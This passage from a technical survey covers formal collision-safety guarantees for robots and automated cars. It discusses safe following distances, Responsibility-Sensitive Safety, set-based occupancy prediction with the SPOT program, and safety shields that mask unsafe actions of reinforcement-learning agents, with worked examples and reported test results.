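| Person stops | V²/2b_o | 0.75 m |

Passive safety needs the first three distances, 3.03 m in total, and passive friendly safety needs all five, or 5.28 m. For an obstacle that never moves, 1.31 m would be enough.

The proof of passive safety requires that, whenever the robot is moving, the gap exceeds v²/2b + Vv/b, the room needed for an immediate stop. If the robot accelerates after passing the longer test, the condition still holds at the next decision. If it brakes, the condition holds throughout, because the room needed shrinks at least as fast as the gap. The same reasoning applies at every later decision.

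Because the bounds are symbols rather than specific numbers, the theorems cover every robot and obstacle that fit them. Mitsch and colleagues also proved passive safety for a robot that knows its position only to within a fixed error, which it must add to the gap, and for a robot whose brakes deliver less than the controller commands. Further proofs show that a robot following such rules can still reach waypoints and cross intersections.

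Some of the caution came from the simplicity of the first model. A robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle 2 m in circumference never gets more than 0.64 m from its starting point, but the original condition reserves 4 m for one second of travel. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a refined version, which measures the distance to the arc itself, is also safe.

All these results depend on V, the assumed speed limit. A runner who exceeds it can reach the robot before it has stopped, and the theorem does not apply to that encounter. Setting V high enough for every runner makes the gap larger even when nobody is running.

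### Collisions that are someone else's fault

On a road, traffic law supplies assumptions that a warehouse or a pavement can't. Legal safety is the guarantee that the ego agent causes no collision as long as others obey the traffic rules assumed. If L(s) contains the moves that those rules and the laws of physics allow the others in state s, the condition for a single step is the robust one from the previous section, with b limited to L(s):

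∃a ∀b ∈ L(s): δ(s, a, b) ∈ X.

Wang and Althoff assume, among other things, that other cars respect speed limits, do not reverse and keep to permitted lanes. They use these assumptions to calculate each car's predicted occupancy, the area it could cover at a future time.

Legal safety can permit actions that passive safety forbids, and vice versa. Legal safety lets the ego agent cross a junction on green, even though someone running the red light could hit it while it is moving. Passive safety might forbid that crossing, but it would permit an emergency stop in front of a driver who cannot react in time.

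The definition also affects which collisions researchers count. Krasowski and colleagues reported no collisions for their shielded agents on a motorway, but they had excluded scenarios in which another vehicle caused the collision, for example by hitting the ego agent from behind. That count is the right test of legal safety, but it doesn't measure how often the car would be in an accident.

A German amendment of 2021 requires automated vehicles to obey traffic rules and to have a system for avoiding and reducing damage, with special provisions for unavoidable harm. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) observe that somebody must determine whether a given collision could still have been avoided. The legal test therefore requires the same difficult calculation as identifying inevitable collision states. A car that wrongly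 judges a collision unavoidable will prepare for impact when it could have swerved, while one that decides too late loses time in which it could have made the impact less severe.

### The safe following distance

For a car in a lane, legal safety leads to a short formula. Let the follower drive at v_f and the leader at v_l, let both brake at up to a, and let t be the follower's reaction time. If the leader makes an emergency stop, it travels v_l²/2a. The follower covers v_f·t before its brakes act, and then another v_f²/2a. It stays behind the leader if the initial gap is at least

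d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/2a + v_f·t.

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Krasowski and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.32 s and braking of 11.5 m/s², a common value for a mid-sized car. For a follower at 30 m/s and a leader at 20 m/s, this gives

(900 − 400)/23 + 30 × 0.32 = 21.7 + 9.6 ≈ 31.3 m.

If both vehicles were travelling at 30 m/s, the required gap would be only the 9.6 m reaction distance. That gap is safe only if the follower brakes as well as the leader. In the worked case, a follower that could brake at only 8 m/s² would need 48.5 m instead of 31.3 m.

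### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to turn such calculations into a code of conduct is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It has five rules: keep a safe distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another. RSS turns these into formulas and specifies a proper response when a distance becomes too short. If every road user responded properly and the assumed limits held, there would be no collisions.

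Its following distance allows for a follower that is still accelerating when the leader brakes, and it uses separate braking limits for the two cars:

d_RSS = v_f·ρ + ½αρ² + (v_f + αρ)²/2b_min − v_l²/2b_max.

Here ρ is the response time, α the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min the braking the follower commits to, and b_max the hardest braking expected of the leader. With the earlier speeds, ρ = 0.32 s, α = 3 m/s², b_min = 8 m/s² and b_max = 11.5 m/s², the formula gives a distance of 52.3 m.

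The result depends heavily on the chosen limits. Krasowski and colleagues note that, in their own method, bounds that are too wide leave the car little room to drive, while bounds that are too narrow make it unsafe. RSS leaves the values to regulators. Those values may still be wrong on an icy road, but others can inspect and dispute them more easily than assumptions implicit in a learned prediction.

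Wang and Althoff point out that the worst-case predictions in RSS refer to points in time, whereas their own cover whole intervals and therefore exclude collisions in between. This can matter when the safe gap is calculated by comparing stopping positions. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² follows a loaded lorry at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². The car stops in 45 m and the lorry in 50 m, so, leaving reaction time aside, the calculation requires no gap. But the car gains 8.3 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so if it starts 5 m behind, it hits the lorry while both are still moving. The designer can prevent this by always assuming that the leader may brake at least as hard as the follower, but this makes the required gap longer.

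A safe following distance is not enough at junctions. The intersection method from the previous section that wrongly treats braking as always safe took its predictions of other traffic from RSS. A defender of RSS can answer that it has a separate rule for right of way, and that a shield that uses only some of the RSS rules can't claim the guarantee that depends on all of them.

A code based on responsibility also faces a moral objection, because it could excuse a car for harm it might have prevented. The fifth rule addresses this by requiring a driver who is in the right to evade a crash if that is possible without causing another. The car must then work out in a fraction of a second whether a safe evasive manoeuvre exists.

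### From two seconds to unlimited time

A car at a safe following distance is in a state from which it can always brake to safety. Wang and Althoff base their guarantee on the set of all such states, the invariably safe set S. A state belongs to S if some collision-free manoeuvre leads from it to another state in S, whatever other road users do within the assumed rules. Computing all of S would take too much computation, so they use a smaller set based on safe distances. A car that stays in its lane only has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, because the law makes the driver behind it responsible for the gap between them. A car that changes lanes must also leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind it in the new lane.

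The shield accepts a plan only if it avoids every predicted occupancy up to the planning horizon, say two seconds, and ends in S. The guarantee for unlimited time then follows by induction:

1. At the start, the ego agent has a plan that meets both conditions.
2. In each planning cycle, the shield looks for a new plan that meets them from the current state. If it finds one, the ego agent switches to it.
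3. If it finds none, the ego agent continues with the old plan, which is still valid because it already allowed for everything the others may legally do.
4. If the old plan runs out, the ego agent is in S, where a fail-safe manoeuvre such as braking behind the leader keeps it safe from then on.

The ego agent therefore always has a collision-free way to continue indefinitely, even though the shield never checks more than two seconds of detailed motion. Step 4 would fail without the condition on the final state.

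The final condition increases the gap a plan requires. In the worked example, a car 31.3 m behind the leader must start its braking response at once if the leader brakes. To commit to another 0.4 s at 30 m/s, it needs 12 m more, or 43.3 m, because the leader could begin its emergency stop as soon as the plan starts.

### When the leader breaks the rules

The induction fails as soon as someone makes a move outside L(s). Suppose the leader hits a broken-down lorry and stops dead, which the braking limit of 11.5 m/s² excluded. The follower, 31.3 m behind, covers 9.6 m before it reacts and has 21.7 m left for braking. It arrives at √(900 − 2 × 11.5 × 21.7) ≈ 20 m/s. This equals the leader's original speed because the formula subtracted the distance the leader would have needed to stop at that limit. To avoid a collision in this case, the follower would have to keep 48.7 m away.

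A car that cuts in illegally causes a different kind of failure. If it appears 15 m ahead at 20 m/s, the ego agent has left the invariably safe set through no action of its own. If the other driver keeps a steady speed, the ego agent can still recover, since it needs only about 7.5 m to slow to 20 m/s. It can then open a safe gap, and the induction restarts. But if the other driver brakes fully right after cutting in, the cars collide about 1.1 seconds later at a relative speed of nearly 14 m/s. The ego agent is legally safe in both cases.

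When Wang and Althoff's system detects a violation, it drops or loosens whichever assumption the other driver broke, so that later predictions include similar behaviour. The first violation is still not covered. If the shield then finds no safe plan, the ego agent can continue with its last verified plan or hand over to an emergency planner meant to reduce the damage.

Krasowski and colleagues found that the human drivers in their German motorway recordings failed to keep the safe distance from the car ahead. Wang and Althoff's guarantee assumes that the driver behind keeps that distance, so ordinary traffic can violate that assumption before anything has visibly gone wrong.

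## How can the future positions of other road users be bounded?

Legal safety holds only if the predicted occupancy contains every place that another road user could legally reach. Set-based prediction is one way to compute such an area. It starts with every state consistent with the sensor readings, applies every motion within stated limits rather than only the most probable one, and returns the region the road user could occupy during each short time interval. A plan passes the shield's check if the ego agent stays outside these regions.

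Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, note that nobody can compute the exact region a realistic car could reach. They instead compute an over-approximation, a region that certainly contains the exact one and may be larger. Overestimating the region can reduce the ego agent's progress, but it can't make the agent miss a possible collision.

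A free program called SPOT performs the calculation. *SPOT* (Koschi and Althoff, 2017) describes the first version, which covered only vehicles. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) adds pedestrians, cyclists and hidden road users, and reports tests in real cars. Wang and Althoff's shield gets its predictions from this work.

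### From a measurement to a region

The calculation begins with a measurement and its possible error. In an example from *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023), sensors measure another car's position to within 0.1 m and its velocity to within 0.1 m/s in each direction, so the starting point is a small box of possible states.

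Next comes a motion model, which can be very crude. SPOT treats the car as a point that may accelerate in any direction, forwards, backwards or sideways, by at most a. If the car starts at position p₀ with velocity v₀, then after t seconds it must be inside a circle with centre c(t) and radius r(t):

c(t) = p₀ + v₀t,  r(t) = ½at².

The centre is where the car would be at constant velocity. The radius is the farthest it can get from there, by accelerating at the limit in one direction the whole time. With a = 8 m/s², the circle grows quickly:

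| Time ahead | Position uncertainty either way | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.3 m² |
| 1 s | 4 m | 50 m² |
| 2 s | 16 m | 804 m² |
| 3 s | 36 m | 4,072 m² |

Measurement error matters much less. In Kochdumper and Bak's example, it adds 0.1 m at the start and another 0.1 m each second, for a total of 0.3 m after two seconds.

The limit of 8 m/s² comes from the grip of tyres on a good, dry road. It still holds on ice, since a car with less grip can change its motion less. Ice is a problem for the ego agent's own braking, which may be weaker than assumed. A car with better tyres could exceed the limit. Wang and Althoff allow 11.5 m/s², which increases the uncertainty after two seconds from 16 m to 23 m.

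### Why points in time are not enough

A program can't check infinitely many moments, and checking only a few can miss a collision. Suppose two cars, each 4.8 m long, drive towards each other in the same lane at 20 m/s, with 5 m between their front bumpers. Half a second later, each would be 10 m further on, and their rear bumpers would be 5.4 m apart. Checks at 0 and 0.5 seconds would find no overlap, even though the cars would have collided in between. Allowing for the 1 m of uncertainty that builds up in half a second would still leave a gap between them.

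SPOT therefore computes a region for each time interval that contains every position the car could have during that interval. Althoff and Magdici draw a hexagon around the circle at the start of the interval, the circle at its end, and everything between them. For a car at 20 m/s and the interval from 1.5 to 2 seconds, the centre moves from 30 m to 40 m ahead, while the radius grows from 9 m to 16 m. The hexagon reaches from 21 m to 56 m ahead, and up to 16 m to each side.

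The calculation so far treats the car as a point. To account for its size, the program moves the corners of the hexagon outwards by half the car's length and half its width. If the car is 4.8 m long and 2 m wide, the region then extends from 18.6 m to 58.4 m ahead and is 34 m wide.

This last step is correct only if the car keeps pointing the same way, which the early version assumed. The 2020 version replaces the assumption with a bound. In t seconds, a car with initial speed v₀ can turn by at most

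arcsin(at/v₀).

For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the program allows heading changes of up to 24 degrees after one second and 53 degrees after two. After 2.5 seconds the car could have stopped, so the program allows every heading.

Long intervals produce false alarms because the region combines positions the car could occupy only at quite different moments. Althoff and Magdici suggest starting with steps of half a second. If the ego agent's area overlaps a region, the program splits that interval in two and checks each half.

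### Three over-approximations

A region 34 m wide covers the whole road and the pavements on both sides. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, Koschi (2021) points out that if predictions used only physical limits, the ego agent could not pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car might swerve into it. SPOT therefore combines the region above, O₁, with two others that account for traffic rules.

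The second region, O₂, follows the lanes. It is based on the assumptions that the car stays in lanes it may use, does not reverse, and drives at most 20% above the speed limit. It also accounts for limited engine power, which reduces the car's greatest forward acceleration as it gets faster above a certain speed. Sideways movement within the permitted lanes is unrestricted. If the car is travelling at a speed limit of 20 m/s, with the 2020 version's default engine setting, its centre could be 56 m ahead after two seconds under O₁, but only about 45 m ahead under O₂.

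A driver who cuts a corner can get further along the road than one who keeps to the middle of the lane, so the program measures distance along the inner edge of each bend. Where a left-hand bend turns into a right-hand one, the measured path jumps straight from one edge to the other. No car can do that, but the path is at least as short as any real one, so the region reaches at least as far as any real car.

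The third region, O₃, is an area that other drivers must leave free. Without it, a car in the next lane could always cut in just in front of the ego agent, and on a multi-lane road few plans would pass the check. The law requires drivers who change lanes to leave enough room, so SPOT removes the safe distance around the ego agent from the prediction for cars in neighbouring lanes. The final region is

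O = (O₁ ∩ O₂) \ O₃.

O still contains the set R of all positions that the real car can reach while obeying every assumed limit. The car's motions respect the acceleration limit, so R lies inside O₁. They also respect the lane rules, so R lies inside O₂, and they never enter O₃. Every position in R therefore belongs to O. The argument holds only if all three parts are correct. If the map shows a lane narrower than it really is, O₂ leaves out positions that the car can reach, and so does O.

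Because the program subtracts O₃, the safe error here is the opposite one, making the region too small rather than too large. The first version of SPOT therefore calculates the safe distance with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits an automated car, although a human driver needs about one second. The 2020 version uses one second by default. At 20 m/s, this increases the distance travelled during the reaction time from 6 m to 20 m. The ego agent gains room, but the guarantee now depends on other drivers leaving that extra space when they merge.

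The 2020 version also removes areas that a car can't reach because of its turning circle, and areas it may not enter because someone else has right of way. An optional step, which Koschi and Althoff developed in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, accounts for how road users restrict one another. For example, a car can't drive through a stationary vehicle in front of it.

Intersecting regions is fast, but the result can be larger than necessary. Kochdumper and Bak show this with a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a no-passing sign 22 m ahead. Cutting away the forbidden area beyond the sign leaves the opposite lane available right up to the sign. But a car in that lane one metre before the sign can't return to its own lane in time, so a driver who obeys the sign would never be there. Their method tracks which accelerations lead to which positions, and also removes positions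 from which the car can no longer avoid breaking the rule. The result is smaller and still contains all legal behaviour.

Althoff and Magdici tested how much of their predicted region a car could reach. They used a search program to steer a detailed model of a BMW 320i, with separate tyre forces for each wheel, towards as many different positions as possible. In every half-second interval up to three seconds, the simulated car got close to the edge of the region. The regions are therefore fairly tight for a driver who uses the full grip of the tyres, but they look excessive in ordinary traffic because drivers rarely do that. The search took about ten hours, whereas the prediction took a fraction of a second.

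### When a road user breaks a rule

In every planning cycle, SPOT compares sensor measurements with the limits it has assumed for each road user. If a road user has exceeded one of these limits, SPOT loosens it for that road user alone. For example, if a car drives at 27 m/s where the speed limit is 20 m/s, SPOT raises the car's assumed maximum speed from 24 m/s to 29 m/s, which is the measured speed plus a margin of a tenth of the speed limit.

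By default, the program allows a car to change only to lanes that run in its own direction. If the car enters an oncoming lane, the program allows all adjacent lanes. If the car leaves the road, the program drops every rule that depends on the road, leaving only the acceleration region O₁.

Dropping a rule can only enlarge the region, because every motion allowed before is still allowed. Althoff and Magdici stress that running a number of simulations lacks this property, since dropping a rule may produce different paths that no longer cover the old ones.

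The safe-distance rule needs no such check because it protects the ego agent's lane only from cars still in other lanes. As soon as a car has cut in, the program predicts its motion as it would for any other car in that lane.

### Road users out of sight

A prediction that covers only detected road users would miss a child hidden behind a parked van. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) applied set-based methods to this problem by including imaginary vehicles that might have right of way. Koschi and Althoff (2020) extended the idea to all hidden vehicles, pedestrians and stationary obstacles that could matter to the ego agent.

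The program first determines the field of view, the area in which the sensors are certain to detect every road user. A hidden road user can enter this area only across its edge. Wherever a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge, the program places an imaginary road user, called a phantom, if one could get in the ego agent's way. It then predicts the phantom's movements in the same way as any other road user's.

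A phantom stands for every road user who might be there, so its starting state covers a wide range. A phantom car on a crossing road may have any speed from zero to the assumed maximum. A phantom pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. On the road ahead of the ego agent, the worst case is a stationary vehicle just out of sight, so the program places a phantom like that there. The ego agent must then always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

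In a simulated Munich junction, the sensors had a range of 33 m and other vehicles blocked part of the view. The program created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantoms. If several phantom vehicles approach along the same lane, the program keeps only the nearest, because its region already covers the threat from those behind it.

To place the phantoms, the program needs a map of the places where people can appear. The designer has to mark a house door next to the road as a separate source of pedestrians.

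### Test drives around Munich

Koschi and Althoff installed the program in a BMW 7 Series and made four test drives on one afternoon in March 2019. The 17 km route ran from Unterschleißheim to Munich, along urban and rural roads with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. In 29,818 planning steps, the program predicted the movements of 163,715 detected road users and 211,863 phantoms, apparently counting the same car again at each step. The predictions reached three seconds ahead.

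A planner then looked for paths that avoided all the predicted regions and usually ended with the car at rest. It found one in all but "a few situations", though Koschi and Althoff do not say how many. In one of these, the software had no right-of-way information, so it predicted that an oncoming car might turn across the ego agent's lane. The map also had no lane for a cyclist riding beside the ego agent, so the software treated the cyclist as having left the road and predicted a full circle of possible positions. More information about the road would have made both regions smaller.

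The planner processed the recordings after the drives because the authorities had not yet approved its use on public roads. The experiment therefore shows that the regions leave enough room for collision-free plans in real traffic, but not what would have happened if a car had followed those plans. It was also only a limited test of the phantoms. The field of view was a fixed rectangle of 100 by 60 m with no blocked areas, so there were no phantoms behind obstacles such as parked vans.

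In an earlier test, a BMW 5 Series did drive according to the predictions. It crossed a car park at 2 m/s, and each plan ended in a stop within 1.6 seconds. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the car could not verify a new plan, so it carried out the last verified one and stopped. It drove on after the pedestrian walked away.

On the public roads, some of the default limits were too narrow. The program had to raise the acceleration limit for only 0.03% of the motor vehicles, but for 6.9% of the pedestrians. It raised the pedestrians' speed limit of 2 m/s in 5.8% of cases, and dropped the lane and road rules for 31% of the cyclists. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these corrections to noisy measurements and gaps in the map. Some violations were real, however, and a limit of 2 m/s doesn't account for a person running until the sensors detect it. In a separate check of the motion limits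 by Althoff and Magdici, none of 1,074 vehicles recorded on a Los Angeles highway left its predicted region.

Predicting two seconds ahead took 9.9 milliseconds per planning cycle on average, on a processor slowed to about a third of its normal speed. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of road users and the length of the prediction. Koschi and Althoff consider the method fast enough to replan 50 times per second, which allows 20 milliseconds per plan. The average is within this limit, but the standard deviation was 12 milliseconds, so some cycles must have taken far longer. They attribute most of the slow cycles to other software on the same computer. In Wang and Althoff's shield, whose code they had not optimised for speed, the prediction took 185 milliseconds.

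Researchers still disagree about how much the method slows the ego agent. Koschi and Althoff maintain that it does not make the agent overly conservative. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes worst-case regions as safe but often too conservative to plan with, and other researchers try to shrink them with learned predictions. The test drives do not settle the matter, because a car can find a safe path and still make slow progress, and Koschi and Althoff did not measure how much time the car would have lost.

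### What a most likely path can prove

Most prediction software for automated cars estimates what other people will probably do. Koschi recommends such estimates for comfort, because a car that expects its neighbour to continue at a steady speed can drive smoothly. The two kinds of prediction support different conclusions, however:

| Prediction | If the plan avoids it | If the plan overlaps it |
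|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | No collision, provided the other road user follows exactly that path | A collision, if the other road user follows exactly that path |
| Set of all assumed motions | No collision, whichever of these motions occurs | No conclusion, because the overlap may contain positions that nobody will or can reach |

Predicting several likely paths does not make the collision check a proof of safety, because a driver can take infinitely many paths. An estimated collision probability of zero is not a proof either, as Althoff and Magdici note. A real driver might still hit the ego agent even if none of a thousand simulated drivers does.

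Sets of possible positions do not show which motions are likely, and after three seconds a car's position is uncertain by 36 m either way, which is too much for planning an overtaking manoeuvre. Althoff and Magdici therefore combine sets with predictions of likely behaviour. The ego agent makes a long plan from the predictions, then uses sets to verify only the first part of the plan and a fail-safe manoeuvre that follows that part.

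They demonstrated this in a simulation with traffic recorded on the Los Angeles highway. The ego agent started at 20 m/s with a plan for the next five seconds. They altered another car's path so that it twice swerved towards the ego agent's lane and back. The first time, the ego agent could still verify the next part of its plan and drove on. The second time it could not, so it carried out the fail-safe manoeuvre until it found a new safe plan.

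## How does a shield filter driving manoeuvres in traffic?

A shield can use predicted occupancies, which show where other road users could be, to decide which manoeuvres a learning agent may choose. Krasowski and colleagues built such a shield in 2020 for lane changes on motorways. Their agent can normally change to the left lane, change to the right lane, or stay in its lane. If none of these actions passes the check, the shield switches to a verified adaptive cruise control.

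The agent bases its choice on 16 numbers. They give the distance and relative speed of up to six surrounding vehicles, the agent's own speed and acceleration, and its distance from a goal area further along the road. The agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision, and also loses points for driving closer to another car than the safe distance.

### One decision on a motorway

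In a hypothetical case, the ego agent drives at 30 m/s in the middle of three lanes. A car 60 m ahead in the same lane is doing 25 m/s. In the left lane, another car approaches at 35 m/s from 20 m behind, and the right lane is empty. The goal lies in the left lane, so the policy would like to move left. Before it can choose, the shield goes through four steps:

1. It drops actions that make no sense, such as moving left from the leftmost lane. All three survive here.
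2. A planner turns each remaining action into a trajectory. It generates candidates up to 2.7 seconds long with different durations, final speeds and sideways offsets, discards those the car can't physically drive, and ranks the rest by a cost function. It assumes that a lane change takes two seconds.
3. The shield appends full braking to the trajectory. The car never carries out this braking, which serves only to test whether the trajectory ends in an invariably safe state.
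4. The shield compares the area the ego agent would cover in each time interval with the occupancies that SPOT predicts for the other vehicles. If they overlap, the action fails.

Suppose the ego agent plans to carry on at a steady 30 m/s behind a car that is 60 m ahead and travelling at 25 m/s. If the car ahead begins an emergency stop at 11.5 m/s², it comes to rest after 25²/23 = 27.2 m. If the ego agent holds its speed for T seconds and then brakes equally hard, it travels 30T + 39.1 m before stopping. The plan is safe if this distance is less than 60 + 27.2 m, so T can be at most about 1.6 seconds. The shield therefore allows a plan that holds this speed for 1.5 seconds but rejects one that holds it for 2.7 seconds.

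Moving left fails the safety check because of the faster car. The formula for the safe following distance requires that car to be at least 25.3 m behind the ego agent. Even at a steady speed, it would close the gap by 10 m during the lane change, leaving only 10 m. Moving right passes. The action mask is therefore 0 for left, 1 for carrying on and 1 for right.

If all three actions had failed the safety check, the cruise control would have taken over. It serves as the fail-safe manoeuvre because it can stay in the lane and keep a safe distance indefinitely. The agent can't abandon a lane change once it has begun, so the check at the start is especially important.

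### How the mask enters the policy

The policy is a neural network that gives each action a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities π(a|s). If m(a) is the mask, the agent draws its action from

π_m(a|s) = m(a)·π(a|s) / Σ_b m(b)·π(b|s).

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to moving left, 0.3 to carrying on and 0.2 to moving right. If the mask blocks moving left, these become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

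The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Such methods adjust the scores to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and PPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. Huang and Ontañón (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that this still works when a mask from outside the network changes the scores. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant (a very large negative number). Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy.

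The mask does change the gradient, however. If the agent carries on and earns a reward, the update pushes the three scores in these proportions:

| Action | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | −0.5 | 0 |
| Carry on (chosen) | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Move right | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Masking leaves the policy's scores for safe actions unchanged but scales up their probabilities, which PPO's gradient depends on. This contradicts Krasowski and colleagues' argument in the highway study that masking leaves PPO's objective and gradient unchanged because it does not alter the policy's values for safe actions. Huang and Ontañón use the term "naive masking" for drawing actions with the mask but computing updates without it. In their tests on a small strategy game, naive masking made the policy change much more abruptly between updates. On the largest of four maps, agents trained this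 way needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% for correct masking. Agents that lost points for invalid actions, with no mask, mastered only the smallest map.

The zero in the table also means that the agent learns nothing about moving left in states where the shield forbids it, including whether or why it is dangerous.

### Results on German motorways

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their agents on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They used 5.1 hours of traffic from six locations, cut into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each scenario they removed one car, put the ego agent in its place and set the goal where the real car had ended up. They kept a fifth of the scenarios for testing. They also compared a plain network with an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier time steps.

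| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, LSTM | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No shield, plain network | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Shield, LSTM | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Shield, plain network | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The shielded agents caused no collisions in training either. These counts leave out collisions that others caused.

Shielding lowered the goal-reaching rate by between 7.5 and 21.7 percentage points. All four agents drove at almost the same average speeds as the human drivers, so slow driving does not explain the drop. Krasowski and colleagues report that the shielded agents were more cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted occupancies leave little free road. The goals may also have been harder for the shielded agents to reach. Each goal marks a place that a human driver reached in about 12 seconds, and those drivers did not always keep the safe distance that the shielded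 agents had to keep throughout.

The shield made training much slower. An average training step took 5.46 seconds with the shield and 0.112 seconds without it, a factor of 49, because the program had to plan and check trajectories for every action instead of only the chosen one. The paper reports a 16-fold increase, which does not match these figures but probably refers to total training time. The shielded agents needed one million steps and the others three million, which works out to 5.46 million seconds with the shield and 336,000 without it.

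### Taking the shield away after training

Krasowski and colleagues then switched off the shield and tested the agents that had trained with it. The LSTM agent collided in 23% of the test scenarios and the plain one in 27%, whereas agents trained without a shield caused collisions in about 1%. The shield-trained agents' goal-reaching rates were 25% and 62% lower, respectively, than those of the agents trained without a shield. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the shield-trained agents had not learned to handle dangerous situations because they had never experienced them or the penalties that follow.

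In the reverse test, agents that had trained without a shield caused no collisions once they were given one, and they reached the goal in 87% of scenarios. That is as good as the shielded LSTM agent and better than the shielded plain network. Adding the shield after training may therefore be enough if all training happens in simulation, where crashes do no harm. An agent that learns on a real road needs the shield from the start, because its early mistakes would cause real collisions.

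Experiments with games point to a cause inside the network. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents with a mask in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The agents averaged 45.6 points with the mask and −0.9 without it. The network represented states in which an action was allowed much like states in which it was forbidden, with a correlation of about 0.8. Because the mask had blocked forbidden actions during training, the network had not been trained to tell these states apart. Huang and Ontañón saw a smaller decline in their strategy game, where agents still earned 17 to 34 of the usual 40 points after losing the mask. Their mask had covered only part of each action, so the agents already had to avoid some invalid choices themselves.

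Zabounidis and colleagues found a remedy for the games. During training, they made the network also predict which actions the mask would allow. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and agents that relied on their own predicted mask scored 43.2. Because the predictions were right only about 99% of the time, a car that checked its manoeuvres this way would lose its hard guarantee, although it might cope better if the real shield failed.

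### A shield for junctions

City traffic adds vehicles that cross the ego agent's path. In 2022, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the motorway design to junctions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. A regular action now combines a lane choice (left, stay or right), a direction at the next junction (left, straight on or right) and one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s². This gives 3 × 3 × 7 = 63 regular actions, plus the fail-safe action.

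Every 0.4 seconds, the shield discards actions that are meaningless at that moment, for instance because the road offers no such turn. It plans 0.4 seconds of driving for each of the others and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre. There are two to choose from:

- brake as hard as possible to a standstill, or
- accelerate as hard as possible until the car has completely left the junction, then brake to a standstill.

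The second manoeuvre is for a car that would otherwise stop in the middle of the junction. Krasowski and colleagues used only these two manoeuvres to keep the computation fast enough for learning.

Each combination of action and fail-safe manoeuvre must pass two checks. The lane check requires the ego agent to stay within the speed limit and a safe distance behind the predicted occupancy of any vehicle ahead. For a lane change, it also covers all vehicles in the new lane. The junction check finds conflict zones, the places where another vehicle's possible lanes overlap the ego agent's path. The shield uses SPOT's predictions to calculate the earliest moment the other vehicle could reach the zone, and treats the zone as occupied from then on. The combination passes only if the ego agent is never in the zone after that moment.

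Suppose a car 4.5 m long approaches a conflict zone 4 m long at 6 m/s, and its maximum acceleration and braking are both 8 m/s². When its front is 6 m from the zone, it can safely plan to hold this speed for another 0.4 seconds. It would cover 2.4 m in that time, and full braking would then stop it within another 2.25 m, 1.35 m before the zone.

At the next decision, the ego agent is 3.6 m from the zone. If it drives on for 0.4 seconds, it can no longer stop in time, so it must be able to get across. It would need about 1.4 seconds to clear the zone, including the planned 0.4 seconds. If a crossing car is 15 m from the zone at 10 m/s, the action fails because the car could arrive in 1.1 seconds by accelerating at the limit. At its present speed, the car would take 1.5 seconds, and the ego agent would get through just ahead of it. If no other action passes, the ego agent carries out the braking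 manoeuvre it verified at the previous decision and stops 1.35 m short of the zone.

### Results at three junctions in Aachen

The tests used inD, a set of recordings of urban traffic in Aachen. The researchers built 4,829 scenarios from two crossroads and a T-junction, again with the ego agent in place of a recorded vehicle, and set aside 30% for testing. To find out what each check contributed, they also trained agents with only one of the two. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each agent reached the goal, with the share in which it caused a collision in brackets:

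| Agent | Bendplatz (crossroads) | Frankenburg (crossroads) | Heckstraße (T-junction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both checks | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

Only the full shield, with both checks, prevented every collision for which the ego agent was responsible. The lane check ignores cross traffic, and the junction check does not stop the ego agent from hitting the car ahead or cutting in on someone. A fail-safe manoeuvre that passes one check can also fail the other. For example, accelerating out of a junction may avoid a crossing car but cause a crash if there is a queue just beyond the junction. The shield therefore accepts an action only if the same fail-safe manoeuvre passes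 both checks.

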